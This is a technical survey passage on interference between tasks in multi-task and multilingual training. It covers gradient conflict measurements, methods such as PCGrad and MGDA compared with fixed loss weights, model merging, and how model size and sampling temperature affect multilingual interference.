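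Adam's running average of gradients also mixes tasks. With the usual settings, the newest gradient makes up only a tenth of the average, so an update on a mini-batch from task B mostly follows earlier mini-batches, many of them from other tasks. Adam also divides both tasks' gradients by the same number, so the larger one still dominates. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) avoids this mixing by keeping separate averages for each task. Each task's gradient is then divided by a running average of its own size, which almost cancels the effect of multiplying the gradient by a constant. Adjusting a task's influence therefore requires changing its learning rate instead.

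Published cosine similarities usually compare the tasks' raw gradients, not the steps the optimizer takes. A more direct test would apply one task's actual update and measure the other task's loss before and after.

### Where in the network conflict lies

The inner product for a whole network is the sum of the inner products for its layers, so researchers can measure conflict in each layer separately. *Uni-Perceiver-MoE* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) did this for Uni-Perceiver, a model that handles images and text with the same weights, and then added expert routing to reduce the interference it found.

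They first estimate how much a step of fixed length λ for task j lowers the loss of task i:

Δ_j L_i = average of [L_i(θ) − L_i(θ − λ g_j ÷ |g_j|)] ≈ λ × average of [g_i · g_j ÷ |g_j|]

Here L_i is the loss of task i, θ stands for the weights, and |g_j| is the length of the gradient g_j. Dividing by the length removes differences in gradient size. The interference measure compares this improvement with the improvement from an equally long step for task i itself:

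I(i, j) = average of [Δ_j L_i ÷ Δ_i L_i]

A value of 1 means that training on task j helps task i as much as training on task i does, and a negative value means that training on task j harms task i. Zhu and colleagues used a small pre-trained model, sampled 100 batches per task, and reported the results for two feed-forward blocks. The tasks were classifying images, predicting hidden words in text, and captioning images.

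| Task that is trained | Task that is affected | 4th block | 12th block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked text | Image classification | −0.57 | −2.91 |
| Captioning | Image classification | 1.29 | −2.45 |
| Image classification | Masked text | 0.07 | −1.65 |
| Captioning | Masked text | 0.68 | −1.05 |
| Image classification | Captioning | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Masked text | Captioning | 0.01 | 0.19 |

At the 4th block, five of the six effects are positive, though three of those are close to zero. At the 12th, five of the six are negative. Captioning helps both other tasks at the 4th block and harms both at the 12th. This suggests that tasks can share lower layers with little harm, and that they conflict once the network has to prepare different kinds of output.

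The signs in the table are more informative than the sizes. With exact gradients and a small step, the measure would equal the cosine and could not fall below −1. Values such as −2.91 probably occur because a noisy step for image classification barely lowers the loss on other batches of the same task, which makes the denominator small. The model was also already trained, so the negative values may partly reflect conflict at the end of training.

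In newer measurements of a transformer trained on text and images, Hao and colleagues found strong conflict near both the input and the output and less in the middle, in feed-forward and attention weights alike. They attribute the conflict to the different low-level statistics of text and images, and suggest that the middle layers work with more abstract content that the two share. These results don't support a general rule that lower layers cause less conflict when shared.

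In *Beyond Layers*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern between image understanding and image generation. In the 24-layer model Show-o, the average cosine was −0.10 in the shallow layers, −0.02 in the middle layers and −0.135 in the deep layers. The conflict was about half as strong in Janus-Pro-7B, which uses a separate encoder for image understanding.

In these models, conflict between tasks depended on token position as well as depth. Show-o generates an image as a sequence of tokens, and gradients from the first quarter of the sequence had an average cosine of −0.18 with those from image understanding, compared with −0.02 for the last quarter. Early tokens determine the layout, while late ones fill in texture. Early tokens also had larger gradients, but about 80% of the effect of position remained after Jiang and colleagues equalized gradient sizes, so the effect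 came mainly from gradient direction.

Measurements on text alone vary more. *Gradient Vaccine*, an early study of multilingual translation, found that gradients were more similar within language families and that their similarity changed across layers and over training. Hoang and colleagues found that conflicts in their eight-language experiment often concentrated in early or late layers. Sadrieh found that disagreement between phrasings was greatest in the first layers of two Llama models and decreased with depth. In the larger model, the share of weights with opposite signs was 23 percentage points higher in the first layer than in the last.

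These results make sense if conflict appears where the tasks differ. Two phrasings of a question differ in their input but need much the same answer, so most of the conflict should occur in early layers. Languages differ in both input and output, as do text and images, so conflict should appear in both early and late layers. This is only a plausible explanation, since none of these experiments varied input and output separately. Zhu and colleagues' table may even be compatible with it, because it has no values for the first three blocks.

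Sharing a layer may do little harm even when the cosine there is strongly negative, because the layer's gradients may be small. Separating the layers and measuring performance is a better test. Jiang and colleagues trained Show-o with small sets of added weights, either shared throughout or separate for each task in the shallow and deep layers, with 12.6 million trainable weights in both cases. On MME, a test of image understanding, the shared version scored 1,339, the separated version 1,397 and a model trained only on understanding 1,431. On GenEval, which tests image generation, the corresponding scores were 0.550, 0.603 and 0.641. On both tests, separating the shallow and deep layers closed about 60% of the gap between the shared version and the single-task model. Separating the middle layers instead would test whether the choice of layers mattered.

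## Do gradient conflicts explain negative transfer?

Gradient conflict slows learning on individual tasks, but experiments have so far found little link between the amount of conflict and the final scores. Methods that remove conflict usually do no better than a weighted sum of the task losses with well-chosen weights. These results suggest that conflict is not the main cause of negative transfer, because if it were, tasks with more conflict would lose more and removing the conflict would recover the losses.

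### Conflict and transfer on GLUE and DecaNLP

Mueller and colleagues tested whether conflict and negative transfer go together by changing the design of the joint model. They fine-tuned T5-Small on eight GLUE tasks and, in a separate experiment, on nine DecaNLP tasks, which range from translation to answering questions about a passage. One design put a separate output head for each task on a shared encoder, as MT-DNN does. The other also shared a text decoder among all the tasks, and a short label in the input identified the task. These are the GLUE results, averaged over three random seeds:

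| Task | Separate heads, trained alone | Separate heads, joint | Text decoder, trained alone | Text decoder, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 36.2 | 30.3 | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| SST-2 | 90.3 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 90.7 |
| MRPC | 80.8 | 82.6 | 82.9 | 85.2 |
| STS-B | 87.5 | 87.6 | 64.3 | 67.9 |
| QQP | 88.7 | 87.9 | 88.8 | 87.5 |
| MNLI | 80.3 / 80.7 | 78.2 / 78.4 | 80.6 / 81.3 | 79.0 / 79.7 |
| QNLI | 88.0 | 85.8 | 86.9 | 86.3 |
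| RTE | 61.3 | 65.0 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
| Average | 77.1 | 76.2 | 74.5 | 75.6 |

The paper reports higher averages for the models trained alone, 78.06 and 77.55, but these do not match its own task scores. From these averages, it concludes that joint training lowers the GLUE average in both designs. Averaging the task scores gives a drop of 0.9 points with separate heads and a gain of 1.0 points with the text decoder.

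In both designs, joint training lowers scores on CoLA and the three largest GLUE tasks and raises them on RTE and MRPC. On DecaNLP, it raises the average by 1.6 points with separate heads and 4.3 with the text decoder, but translation, summarization and database query generation get worse in both designs. With the larger T5-Base, joint training on GLUE leaves the separate-head average almost unchanged (80.1 alone and 80.0 jointly), though CoLA still falls by 2.4 points.

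Mueller and colleagues then measured two kinds of conflict in the encoder throughout training. For direction, they scaled each task's gradient to length 1 and computed the squared length of the average. With K tasks, this equals 1/K plus (K − 1)/K times the average cosine between pairs of task gradients. For size, they computed how much the gradients' lengths varied relative to their average length.

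Directional conflict between gradients followed a similar course in both designs. The average cosine was noisy at first, then declined and settled. This is consistent with the designs' similar gains and losses. Differences in gradient size don't fit that pattern, because they varied between the designs without visibly affecting transfer. On GLUE, they were smaller with separate heads early in training, while on DecaNLP they were larger with separate heads and grew over time.

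Changing the task labels also reduced some measures of gradient conflict without improving performance. Without any label, the text-decoder model had slightly less directional conflict late in training, but its GLUE average was 69.7 because it had to infer the task from the input. When each task had several differently worded instructions, the gradients were more similar in size, but the average was 73.7, about 2 points lower than with a single fixed label.

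These experiments compare only a few designs. They also average conflict over all tasks, so we can't tell whether CoLA, whose performance fell the most, also had the most conflict.

### Changing one task's companions

A more direct test keeps one task fixed and varies the tasks trained with it. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, did this with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs divided into 20 tasks, such as telling kinds of fish apart. They trained each of three target tasks with randomly chosen companions, in groups of 2, 5, 10 and 20 tasks. They measured conflict as the cosine between the target's gradient and the summed gradient of the whole group, where a lower cosine means more conflict.

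More gradient conflict was associated with worse optimization by several measures, including a loss that was more sensitive to small changes in the weights. But conflict had almost no correlation with accuracy on new images. For the fish task, the group with the lowest cosine similarity between gradients produced the highest accuracy.

The cosine is an imperfect measure of conflict. The summed gradient includes the target task's own gradient, so the cosine falls as the group grows, even if no two tasks conflict. If all the gradients are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine is 0.71 for 2 tasks and 0.22 for 20. Larger groups also bring more training images, which may help the target task and hide some of the harm from conflict.

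Another of their experiments suggests why gradient conflict predicts so little. They split a dataset of clothing images into two halves and treated each half as a task. Training on both halves improved test accuracy on the first, but lowered it when they shuffled the labels of the second. Both effects appeared early, when the training loss was still more than a thousand times its final value. At that point, joint and single-task models with the same training loss already differed in test accuracy, so the harm did not come from a failure to fit the training data.

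Gradient conflict affects how quickly the training loss falls, and only indirectly how well the model handles new data. This distinction matters most for small datasets that a model can memorize, and less in large-scale training, where the training loss stays close to the loss on new data. Xin and colleagues found that the two losses stayed close in translation models trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs, so removing conflict should be more likely to help there.

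### How PCGrad and related methods change the update

PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues proposed for removing the conflicting part of each gradient, works as follows on the gradients from the earlier example, (3, 1) for task A and (−1, 1) for task B:

1. Compute the inner product of the gradients, which is −2. If it were zero or positive, PCGrad would leave both gradients unchanged.
2. Divide the inner product by the squared length of B's gradient, which gives −2 ÷ 2 = −1. Subtract −1 times B's gradient from A's: (3, 1) + (−1, 1) = (2, 2). The result is perpendicular to B's gradient.
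3. Do the same for B, using A's original gradient: (−1, 1) + 0.2 × (3, 1) = (−0.4, 1.2).
4. Add the two edited gradients to get (1.6, 3.2), and take the step against this sum.

With more than two tasks, PCGrad edits each gradient against all the others in random order.

MGDA, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, instead looks for the weighted average of the gradients with the smallest length. In the example, the weights are 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, which gives (0, 1). For a small step of size s, the methods compare as follows:

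| Method | Gradient used for the step | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2, 2) | −8s | 0 |
| PCGrad | (1.6, 3.2) | −8s | −1.6s |
| MGDA | (0, 1) | −s | −s |

PCGrad seems to help B without slowing A, but its step is 26% longer than the plain sum's. When its step is shortened to the same length, A's loss falls by 6.3s and B's by 1.3s, so A improves less than it does with the plain sum. MGDA's step is short, and implementations usually rescale the gradients before combining them.

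PCGrad's step is also a weighted sum of the original gradients, 1.2 times A's plus 2 times B's. Kurin and colleagues prove that this holds in general, so PCGrad amounts to reweighting the task losses at every step, with some randomness when there are more than two tasks.

GradNorm and Gradient Vaccine are related methods. GradNorm adjusts the tasks' loss weights so that all tasks learn at similar rates, without changing the direction of each task's gradient. Gradient Vaccine sets a target cosine similarity for each pair of tasks and changes their gradients when the similarity is below the target, even if the gradients don't conflict.

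None of these methods can remove a conflict that remains at the end of training, and PCGrad may stop at an unbalanced point. In the earlier example, where A's best solution is at (−3, 0) and B's is at (1, 0), the gradients are exactly opposed anywhere on the line between these points. PCGrad then reduces both gradients to zero and stops, possibly much closer to one task's optimum than the other's. Yu and colleagues expect mini-batch noise to usually prevent this, since the measured gradients are rarely exactly opposed.

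### Reported gains and the weighted-sum critique

Yu and colleagues reported large gains for PCGrad. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks, it solved all the tasks in a group of 10 and about 70% in a group of 50, while ordinary joint training solved fewer than half of either group. On CIFAR-100, it reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for separate networks. Adding PCGrad to a network that sends tasks through different modules raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%, which suggests that separating tasks and editing gradients can complement each other.

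Xin and colleagues asked whether such methods achieve anything that fixed weights cannot. Fixed weights are constants, chosen before training, that multiply each task's loss. Xin and colleagues trained small models to translate English into French and Chinese. They tried nine values for French's share of the data, from 10% to 90%, and six learning rates for each, which made 54 models. The best of these models traced a curve of possible trade-offs between the two languages. The researchers then trained models with PCGrad, MGDA, GradNorm and other methods, using the same batch size and number of training steps, and tuned the learning rates for these too.

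Every method's result was on the curve of trade-offs that fixed weights could also reach, so none of the methods reduced the interference itself. In most runs, the task weights that the methods assigned hardly changed during training, so the methods behaved much like fixed weights. Xin and colleagues had chosen a small model of 120 million parameters to increase interference and give the methods a better chance of helping.

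When Romanian, which had only 610,000 training examples, replaced Chinese, fixed weights did better than the other methods on both languages. The best fixed weights were about 0.3 and 0.7, while the other methods settled near equal weights.

The special methods also need more computation and memory, because most use a separate gradient for each task. In these experiments, MGDA cut training speed from 11.5 to 4.8 steps per second. A model with four times as many layers and fixed task weights ran at 5.5 steps per second and improved results in both languages. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) identifies memory use as the main bottleneck for methods that use task gradients.

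Kurin and colleagues gave every task the same weight and used standard precautions against memorization, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They compared this plain sum with PCGrad, MGDA and other methods on three image benchmarks and Meta-World, and none was consistently better than the plain sum. PCGrad was about 35 times slower than the plain sum on CelebA, which has 40 tasks. On Meta-World's 50 robot tasks, a run with the plain sum took 15 hours, while PCGrad took more than a week.

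These results conflict with those of Yu and colleagues, most clearly on Meta-World. Kurin and colleagues think the earlier plain-sum baseline was weak because it did not put the rewards of different tasks on a common scale. When they stabilized the baseline by rescaling rewards and storing more past experience, PCGrad's advantage disappeared.

On CelebA, where the tasks are to recognize attributes of faces, the choice of method matters less than the details of the experiment. Xin and colleagues found published average errors for MGDA ranging from 8.25% to 10.82%. In their own test, the error was 9.23% for the weighted sum, 9.35% for PCGrad and 9.53% for MGDA. Kurin and colleagues add that several papers, including the one that introduced PCGrad, report scores on validation data. Researchers also use this data to choose the model, so the scores are often too favorable.

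If PCGrad and similar methods do sometimes help, they may do so by limiting memorization rather than by reducing conflict. Kurin and colleagues removed the precautions against memorization on CelebA and found that a model trained on the plain sum of the task losses brought those losses close to their minimum, then began to overfit. Models trained with PCGrad and similar methods overfitted later, much like a model trained on the plain sum with a penalty on large weights.

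The two critiques disagree about whether weighting the task losses equally is enough. On Cityscapes, where a model labels street scenes and estimates depth, Kurin and colleagues found equal weights competitive, even though one loss was about ten times the other. Xin and colleagues found that most of the best trade-offs came from giving the larger loss a weight below 0.2. Model selection may explain part of the difference, since Kurin and colleagues could pick a different point in training for each metric, which hides trade-offs between tasks.

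### Trade-offs that a weighted sum cannot reach

A mathematical reply to the critique is that minimizing a weighted sum of losses can miss a Pareto-optimal solution. Suppose a network can reach only three pairs of losses for tasks A and B: (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). The last is Pareto optimal because each of the others is worse on one task, and many users would prefer it. With weight w on A and 1 − w on B, the weighted sums are 1 − w, w and 0.6. One of the first two is always 0.5 or less, so no choice of w selects the balanced solution.

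*Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) raised this objection, noting that weighted sums find only the convex part of the trade-off curve, which excludes inward dents like the one in the example. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that this problem can arise even in linear networks. In such cases, a method not limited to fixed weights could find solutions that weighted sums miss.

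The proof shows that such solutions can exist, but Xin and colleagues looked for them and found none. The proof also doesn't show that PCGrad would find them. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* points out that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and that its convergence proof covers only two tasks.

A more practical objection is that tuning fixed weights takes many runs. Xin and colleagues needed 54 to trace one curve for two tasks, and they acknowledge that such a search takes too much compute to be practical in general. A method that finds a good trade-off in one run would be useful even if fixed weights could match it, but it would still have to beat equal weights, which also require no search.

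### Conflict in fine-tuning language models

Recent multilingual experiments are more favorable to gradient editing. Hoang and colleagues fine-tuned four language models with 4 or 8 billion parameters on 1,630 English examples and their translations into seven other languages. Distributed training divides a model's gradients into blocks, and they used PCGrad, MGDA or CAGrad to resolve conflicts separately within each block. CAGrad stays close to the average gradient while maximizing the improvement on the task that improves least.

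All three methods improved the average score on the eight languages by 0.8 to 1.8 points over ordinary fine-tuning with the languages in equal proportions. On five languages not in the training data, the gain was 0.9 to 2.7 points.

The gains don't closely follow the amount of conflict. Gradients conflicted far more in Llama-3-8B than in Qwen3-8B-Base, yet the methods added 0.9 to 1.6 points for Llama and 1.1 to 1.4 for Qwen. Ordinary fine-tuning had also lowered Qwen's average from 68.4 to 67.6, so the methods may have helped partly by preserving skills from pre-training. The baselines did not include a search over fixed language weights, so these results don't resolve the weighted-sum critique.

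Resolving conflicts block by block did not improve quality much over treating the whole model at once, with an average difference of about 0.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The main benefit was that it used 29% less memory than the whole-model version.

Researchers can also separate conflicting tasks before training. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (Choi and Kim, 2026) measured the gradients of 136 image-and-text tasks and divided the tasks into groups along the main lines of gradient disagreement. Choi and Kim fine-tuned a copy of a 3-billion-parameter model on each group, then averaged the copies' weights. The merged model averaged 57.0 over eight benchmarks, compared with 54.3 for joint training on the same number of tokens.

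The merged model did better even though it fitted the training data worse. With four groups, its training loss after two passes over the data was 1.17, compared with 0.37 for the joint model. This agrees with the 2024 finding that training loss does not explain transfer. Choi and Kim attribute the improvement mainly to the choice of groups, but also argue that averaging limits overfitting by keeping the model close to its starting point.

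The type of training may also affect conflict. *Enough Is as Good as a Feast* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own good answers. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B for each of five tasks, merged the copies in pairs, and measured how much of each skill remained after merging.

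Merging models with one common method lowered the instruction-following score from 63.9 to 47.5 for models trained with supervised fine-tuning, but the score stayed at 90.0 for models trained with reinforcement learning. Logic-puzzle scores fell from 86.2 to 35.8 with supervised fine-tuning and from 85.2 to 64.6 with reinforcement learning. Ren and colleagues found the same advantage for reinforcement learning with other merging methods, models and reinforcement-learning algorithms.

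They propose three causes:

- **The model's own answers.** These are already likely under the model, so learning from them requires smaller changes. For mathematics, the total weight change had a length of 6.50 after supervised fine-tuning, 2.36 after supervised training on the model's own correct answers, and 0.78 after reinforcement learning.
- **Shrinking updates.** Reinforcement learning scales each update by how far the reward differs from what the model usually gets. As rewards become consistent, the updates shrink.
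- **Learning from mistakes.** When Ren and colleagues removed the updates from bad answers, the average score on three tasks fell from 73.4 to 68.8, and merging did more damage.

Much of the effect may come from the size of the changes. The conflict measure multiplies two tasks' changes weight by weight and keeps only the negative products, so it falls automatically when the changes are small. A lower value therefore doesn't show that the changes point in more compatible directions.

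Merging also differs from joint training because the copies were trained separately, so their weights could not adapt to each other's tasks. Joint reinforcement learning can still lower performance on a task, as the coding result in *To Mix or To Merge* showed.

### Testing the finished model

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, propose a way to detect when a shared representation can no longer serve its tasks. Their method is based on which answers the trained models get right, so it doesn't count a temporary gradient conflict that leaves those answers unchanged.

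They take two tasks from one family, A₁ and A₂, and two from another, B₁ and B₂. They train four models, one for each pairing of an A task with a B task. A correct answer counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1. For each pairing, E is the average product of the two tasks' results, which is 1 if the tasks always succeed or fail together. They then compute:

S = E(A₁, B₁) + E(A₁, B₂) + E(A₂, B₁) − E(A₂, B₂)

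If each task gets the same examples right whatever its partner, S must lie between −2 and 2. S is the average over examples of A₁ × (B₁ + B₂) + A₂ × (B₁ − B₂). Each A and B is +1 or −1, so one bracket is zero, the other is 2 or −2, and the total for each example is 2 or −2. The average must therefore lie in that range. Physicists use the same inequality to test for quantum correlations, but its use here involves no quantum effects. A value of S above 2 means that at least one task's results depend on which task it trained with.

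In a toy network with three hidden units, S averaged 2.31 over 100 random starts. The model learned three of the pairings almost perfectly, but A₂ and B₂ did worse together, reaching 88% and 86% accuracy, compared with about 95% in other pairings. S fell to 2.04 with four hidden units and 2.00 with six.

A value of S below 2 doesn't show that the network is large enough. With two units, S averaged 1.74, even though A₂ and B₂ reached only about 75% accuracy with either partner. With three units, S does reveal the problem, but so does simply comparing each task's accuracy with different partners.

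A value of S above 2 also has two possible causes. The network may have too little capacity, or training may settle on different solutions for different partners even when capacity is sufficient. Adding hidden units to the toy network removed the excess, which suggests that too little capacity was the cause. Wu and colleagues report a similar pattern in larger image and language models, where dissimilar tasks were more likely than similar ones to raise S above 2.

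## How much interference comes from small models and unbalanced data?

Much of the measured interference between languages occurs because models are too small for their training data or are trained on each language in poor proportions. In one set of translation experiments, a model with only 176 million parameters, which is small by today's standards, was large enough to avoid harm to Spanish. Some interference remains in models with billions of parameters. Nearly all of this evidence comes from training on different languages rather than different kinds of task.

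### The curse of multilinguality

*Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal et al., 2019) introduced the term "curse of multilinguality" for what happens when encoders of a fixed size are pre-trained on more and more languages. Going from 7 languages to 15 improved results, especially for low-resource languages, which have little text of their own and benefit from what the model learns from other languages. Beyond 15, results got worse for both high- and low-resource languages. Average accuracy on XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another, was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

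Their explanation is limited capacity, since each added language leaves fewer parameters for the others. To test this, they widened the encoder from 768 units to 960 for 30 languages and to 1,152 for 100. The wider 30-language model matched the original 7-language model, but the 100-language model still lagged behind. Conneau and colleagues blame this on the vocabulary, which stayed at 150,000 tokens however many languages shared it. In another test, they enlarged the vocabulary of a 100-language model from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and narrowed the network to keep the model's total size constant. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, so part of the curse may come from how the model splits words into tokens.

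Widening the encoder shows that size can make up for the loss, but not that interference disappeared, because a wider model would probably have done better on 7 languages too. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026), which studies models that read text as images, has the same problem. Adding languages lowered results on all five benchmarks even though each language kept the same amount of data, and a larger model more than recovered the losses. But this also compares a large multilingual model with smaller ones. A better test would compare joint and single-language models of the same size, at several sizes.

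### Gains for small languages, losses for large ones

Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, ran this test in 252 languages with very small models, of at most 45 million parameters. They trained some models on between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of a target language, and others on the same text plus text in ten more languages. The target language kept its own tokenizer in both cases, so a worse vocabulary could not have caused any loss.

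They express each result as an amount of text. If a joint model trained on 100 million tokens of Finnish predicts Finnish as well as a Finnish-only model trained on 80 million, joint training has had the same effect as removing 20% of the Finnish text.

Joint training helped languages with 1 million tokens. In the best case, adding similar languages was equivalent to having 33% more text in the target language, and adding dissimilar ones to having 22% more. The gain was only 12% in the smallest models. But joint training hurt languages with 1 billion tokens. Adding another billion tokens in other languages was like removing 63% of the target language's text in the largest models and 88% in the smallest.

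The joint models still trained on all of the target language's text, so lack of exposure to it does not explain their worse performance. Chang and colleagues conclude that the models had run out of capacity, because performance dropped less in larger ones. The percentages may overstate the harm, though. A very small model learns little from its last few hundred million tokens, so even a slight rise in loss can correspond to a large cut in data.

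### Sampling temperature

When languages have very different amounts of text, developers must decide how often to train on each. Many use a single setting for this, the sampling temperature T:

a language's share of training ∝ (its amount of data)^(1/T)

At T = 1, each language's share of training equals its share of the data. Higher temperatures make the shares more equal. Suppose one language has 100 times as much data as another, and training uses as many examples as the two datasets contain together:

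| Temperature | Ratio of examples, large to small | Small language's share | Passes over the small language's data | Large language's data used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 to 1 | 1% | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 10 to 1 | 9% | 9 | 92% |
| 5 | 2.5 to 1 | 28% | 29 | 72% |

At a high temperature, the model therefore trains on less of the large language's data and repeats the small language's examples so often that it may memorize them. Conneau and colleagues used a setting equivalent to a temperature of about 3.3, which gives a ratio of 4 to 1 in this example. They found that moving toward the natural proportions helped English and French but hurt Swahili and Urdu.

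Temperature is a simple way to set fixed task weights. In Xin and colleagues' translation experiments, fixed weights did as well as methods that edit gradients.

### Translation models of four sizes

Shaham and colleagues ran the most thorough study of how model size and data balance affect interference in translation. They compared each joint model with models of the same size trained on one language pair. Their transformers had 11, 44, 176 or 704 million parameters, not counting those for the vocabulary. The data paired English with 15 languages and ranged from 156,000 sentence pairs for Gujarati to 52 million for Czech.

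The main experiment used all 15.2 million English–Spanish pairs and added between an eighth and eight times as much data in French, Czech, Russian and Chinese. When Spanish made up 20% of the total, interference on Spanish was severe in the models with 11 and 44 million parameters and absent in the 176-million model. The 704-million model did clearly better than a Spanish-only model of its size. The extra parameters barely helped Spanish-only models, whose score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, was 34.2 with 176 million parameters and 34.4 with 704 million.

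The model size needed depends on the amount of training data. The 176-million-parameter model trained on 15.2 million Spanish pairs gave nearly the same curve as the 44-million-parameter model trained on 3.8 million, which had a quarter of both the parameters and the data. In the largest model, joint training improved the loss on those 3.8 million pairs by more than 10%, even when there was 32 times as much data in other languages.

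Translation into English suffered much less. Interference appeared only in the 11-million-parameter model, and only when there was a lot of other data. This may be because all the pairs share an output language, so the tasks differ only in their input.

Shaham and colleagues also tested two other possible causes, and neither mattered much:

- **Similarity between languages.** They trained Spanish with an equal amount of French, Czech, Russian or Chinese. The choice made little difference. When they cut Spanish to 118,000 pairs, French helped somewhat more than Chinese in the larger models.
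- **The number of languages.** They divided a fixed amount of other data among 1, 4 or 14 languages. Using more languages helped Spanish slightly when it had few examples and otherwise had almost no effect.

Finally, they trained on all 15 languages at temperatures from 1 to 5. These are average BLEU scores, calculated from their results for each language, for the five languages with the most data and the ten with less:

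| Parameters | Languages | Trained alone | Joint, T = 1 | Joint, T = 2 | Joint, T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million | Five largest | 27.6 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 21.6 |
| 11 million | Ten smaller | 11.9 | 8.2 | 11.3 | 12.6 |
| 44 million | Five largest | 30.3 | 27.7 | 27.4 | 26.5 |
| 44 million | Ten smaller | 12.0 | 11.7 | 15.2 | 15.9 |
| 176 million | Five largest | 31.4 | 30.5 | 30.2 | 29.3 |
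| 176 million | Ten smaller | 11.5 | 14.7 | 17.2 | 16.8 |
| 704 million | Five largest | 31.3 | 31.9 | 31.7 | 30.5 |
| 704 million | Ten smaller | 11.3 | 16.4 | 17.3 | 16.9 |

In the two smaller models, changing the temperature mostly moves the harm from one group to the other. In the two larger ones, a temperature of 2 works better than the customary 5 for both groups. A poor temperature setting can also look like unavoidable interference. In the largest model, the five largest languages score 0.8 points below models trained on each language alone at a temperature of 5, but 0.6 points above them at a temperature of 1.

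The 176-million-parameter model, which was large enough for Spanish and four other languages at the earlier proportions, still loses almost a point on the five largest languages here. Part of this loss may come from less training on each language, because all the models trained for up to 100,000 steps and a joint model had to divide its steps among 15 languages. The gains for the smaller languages may be overstated, because the single-language models used the same training settings regardless of how much data they had, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap. When trained only on Gujarati, the 704-million model scored 1.3 and the 44-million model scored 1.8, which suggests that the larger model memorized its few examples.

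### Why small models neglect rare tasks

Model size and data balance affect interference together, because training uses limited capacity where it lowers the average loss most. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple linear network that can hold only a fixed number of features. The best such network keeps the features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by how much the feature lowers that task's loss.

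Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the data and a rare task 10%. Each has three features of its own, which lower its loss by 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The common task's features then have utilities of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.18, and the rare task's have 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02. A network with room for three features learns nothing about the rare task, however long it trains. There are two ways to change this:

- **Enlarge the network.** A fourth place goes to the rare task's best feature, and the common task loses nothing.
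- **Sample the rare task more often.** If its share rises to 30%, its best feature has a utility of 0.3 and displaces the common task's third feature, which now has a utility of only 0.14.

This matches the translation results, in which raising the temperature of a small model helped some languages at the expense of others.

Huang and colleagues also tracked how tasks competed during training. In one test, they repeatedly withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps and then reintroduced it. Narrow networks learned a little each time, but updates for common tasks soon erased it. Wide networks retained what they had learned and built on it. Once a wide network has learned the common tasks well, the gradients from those tasks weaken and do less damage to other features. Too little capacity can therefore cause interference between gradients, so the two explanations overlap.

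The same pattern appeared in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks, and they had less gradient interference. In the theory, however, the tasks share no features, so they compete for model capacity but learning one can't improve another, as it does with related languages.

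### How much larger must a model be?

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimated how much a dense model must grow to take on more languages without getting worse at any of them. They trained models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters on mixtures of up to 50 languages, with equal amounts of text from each, and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss:

L = L∞ + A × K^φ ÷ N^α + B × K^ψ ÷ D^β

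Here K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens in the language being tested. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The second term is the loss due to limited capacity, and the third is the loss due to limited data.

The exponents φ and ψ describe how the capacity and data terms change as languages are added. The fitted φ is positive (0.11), so more languages require more capacity. The fitted ψ is negative (−0.04), so training on the languages together reduces the text needed for each. Quadrupling the number of languages multiplies the capacity term by 4^0.11, or about 1.16, and the data term by 4^−0.04, or about 0.95.

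To keep the loss constant at the lowest computing cost, each term must return to its earlier value. If the number of languages grows by a factor of r, then:

- the number of parameters must grow by r^(φ/α)
- the text per language must change by r^(ψ/β)

To cover four times as many languages, the model needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 32% less text per language. The total text rises to 2.74 times the original amount, and training computation rises to about 3.8 times the original.

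So the extra capacity needed is modest, but sharing saves little training computation. Training four separate models of the original size, each on a quarter of the languages, would take 4 times the original computation if the four groups were equally hard to learn. The single larger model takes about 4% less than that. Its main advantage is storage, because it has 1.4 times the original number of parameters, while the four separate models together have 4 times. But it does 1.4 times as much computation per token as each separate model.

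The formula assumes that every language has enough text for an equal share, which many low-resource languages do not, and it does not account for the effect of repeating text. In principle, multilingual models might need even less extra capacity. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that a model's representation space only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of languages to keep an ideal structure. Trained models still fell short of this ideal as languages were added.

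Models with 2 billion parameters still showed interference. Longpre and colleagues compared single-language models with models trained on equal parts of two languages, and scored how much text each needed to reach the same loss. A score of zero means the second language made no difference, and a negative score means it slowed learning. The average was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. By their formula, a score of −0.39 corresponds to about 20% more text in the target language. Most of these scores are estimates from a fine-tuning test that takes less compute. For pairs that interfered, the score was closer to zero in larger models.

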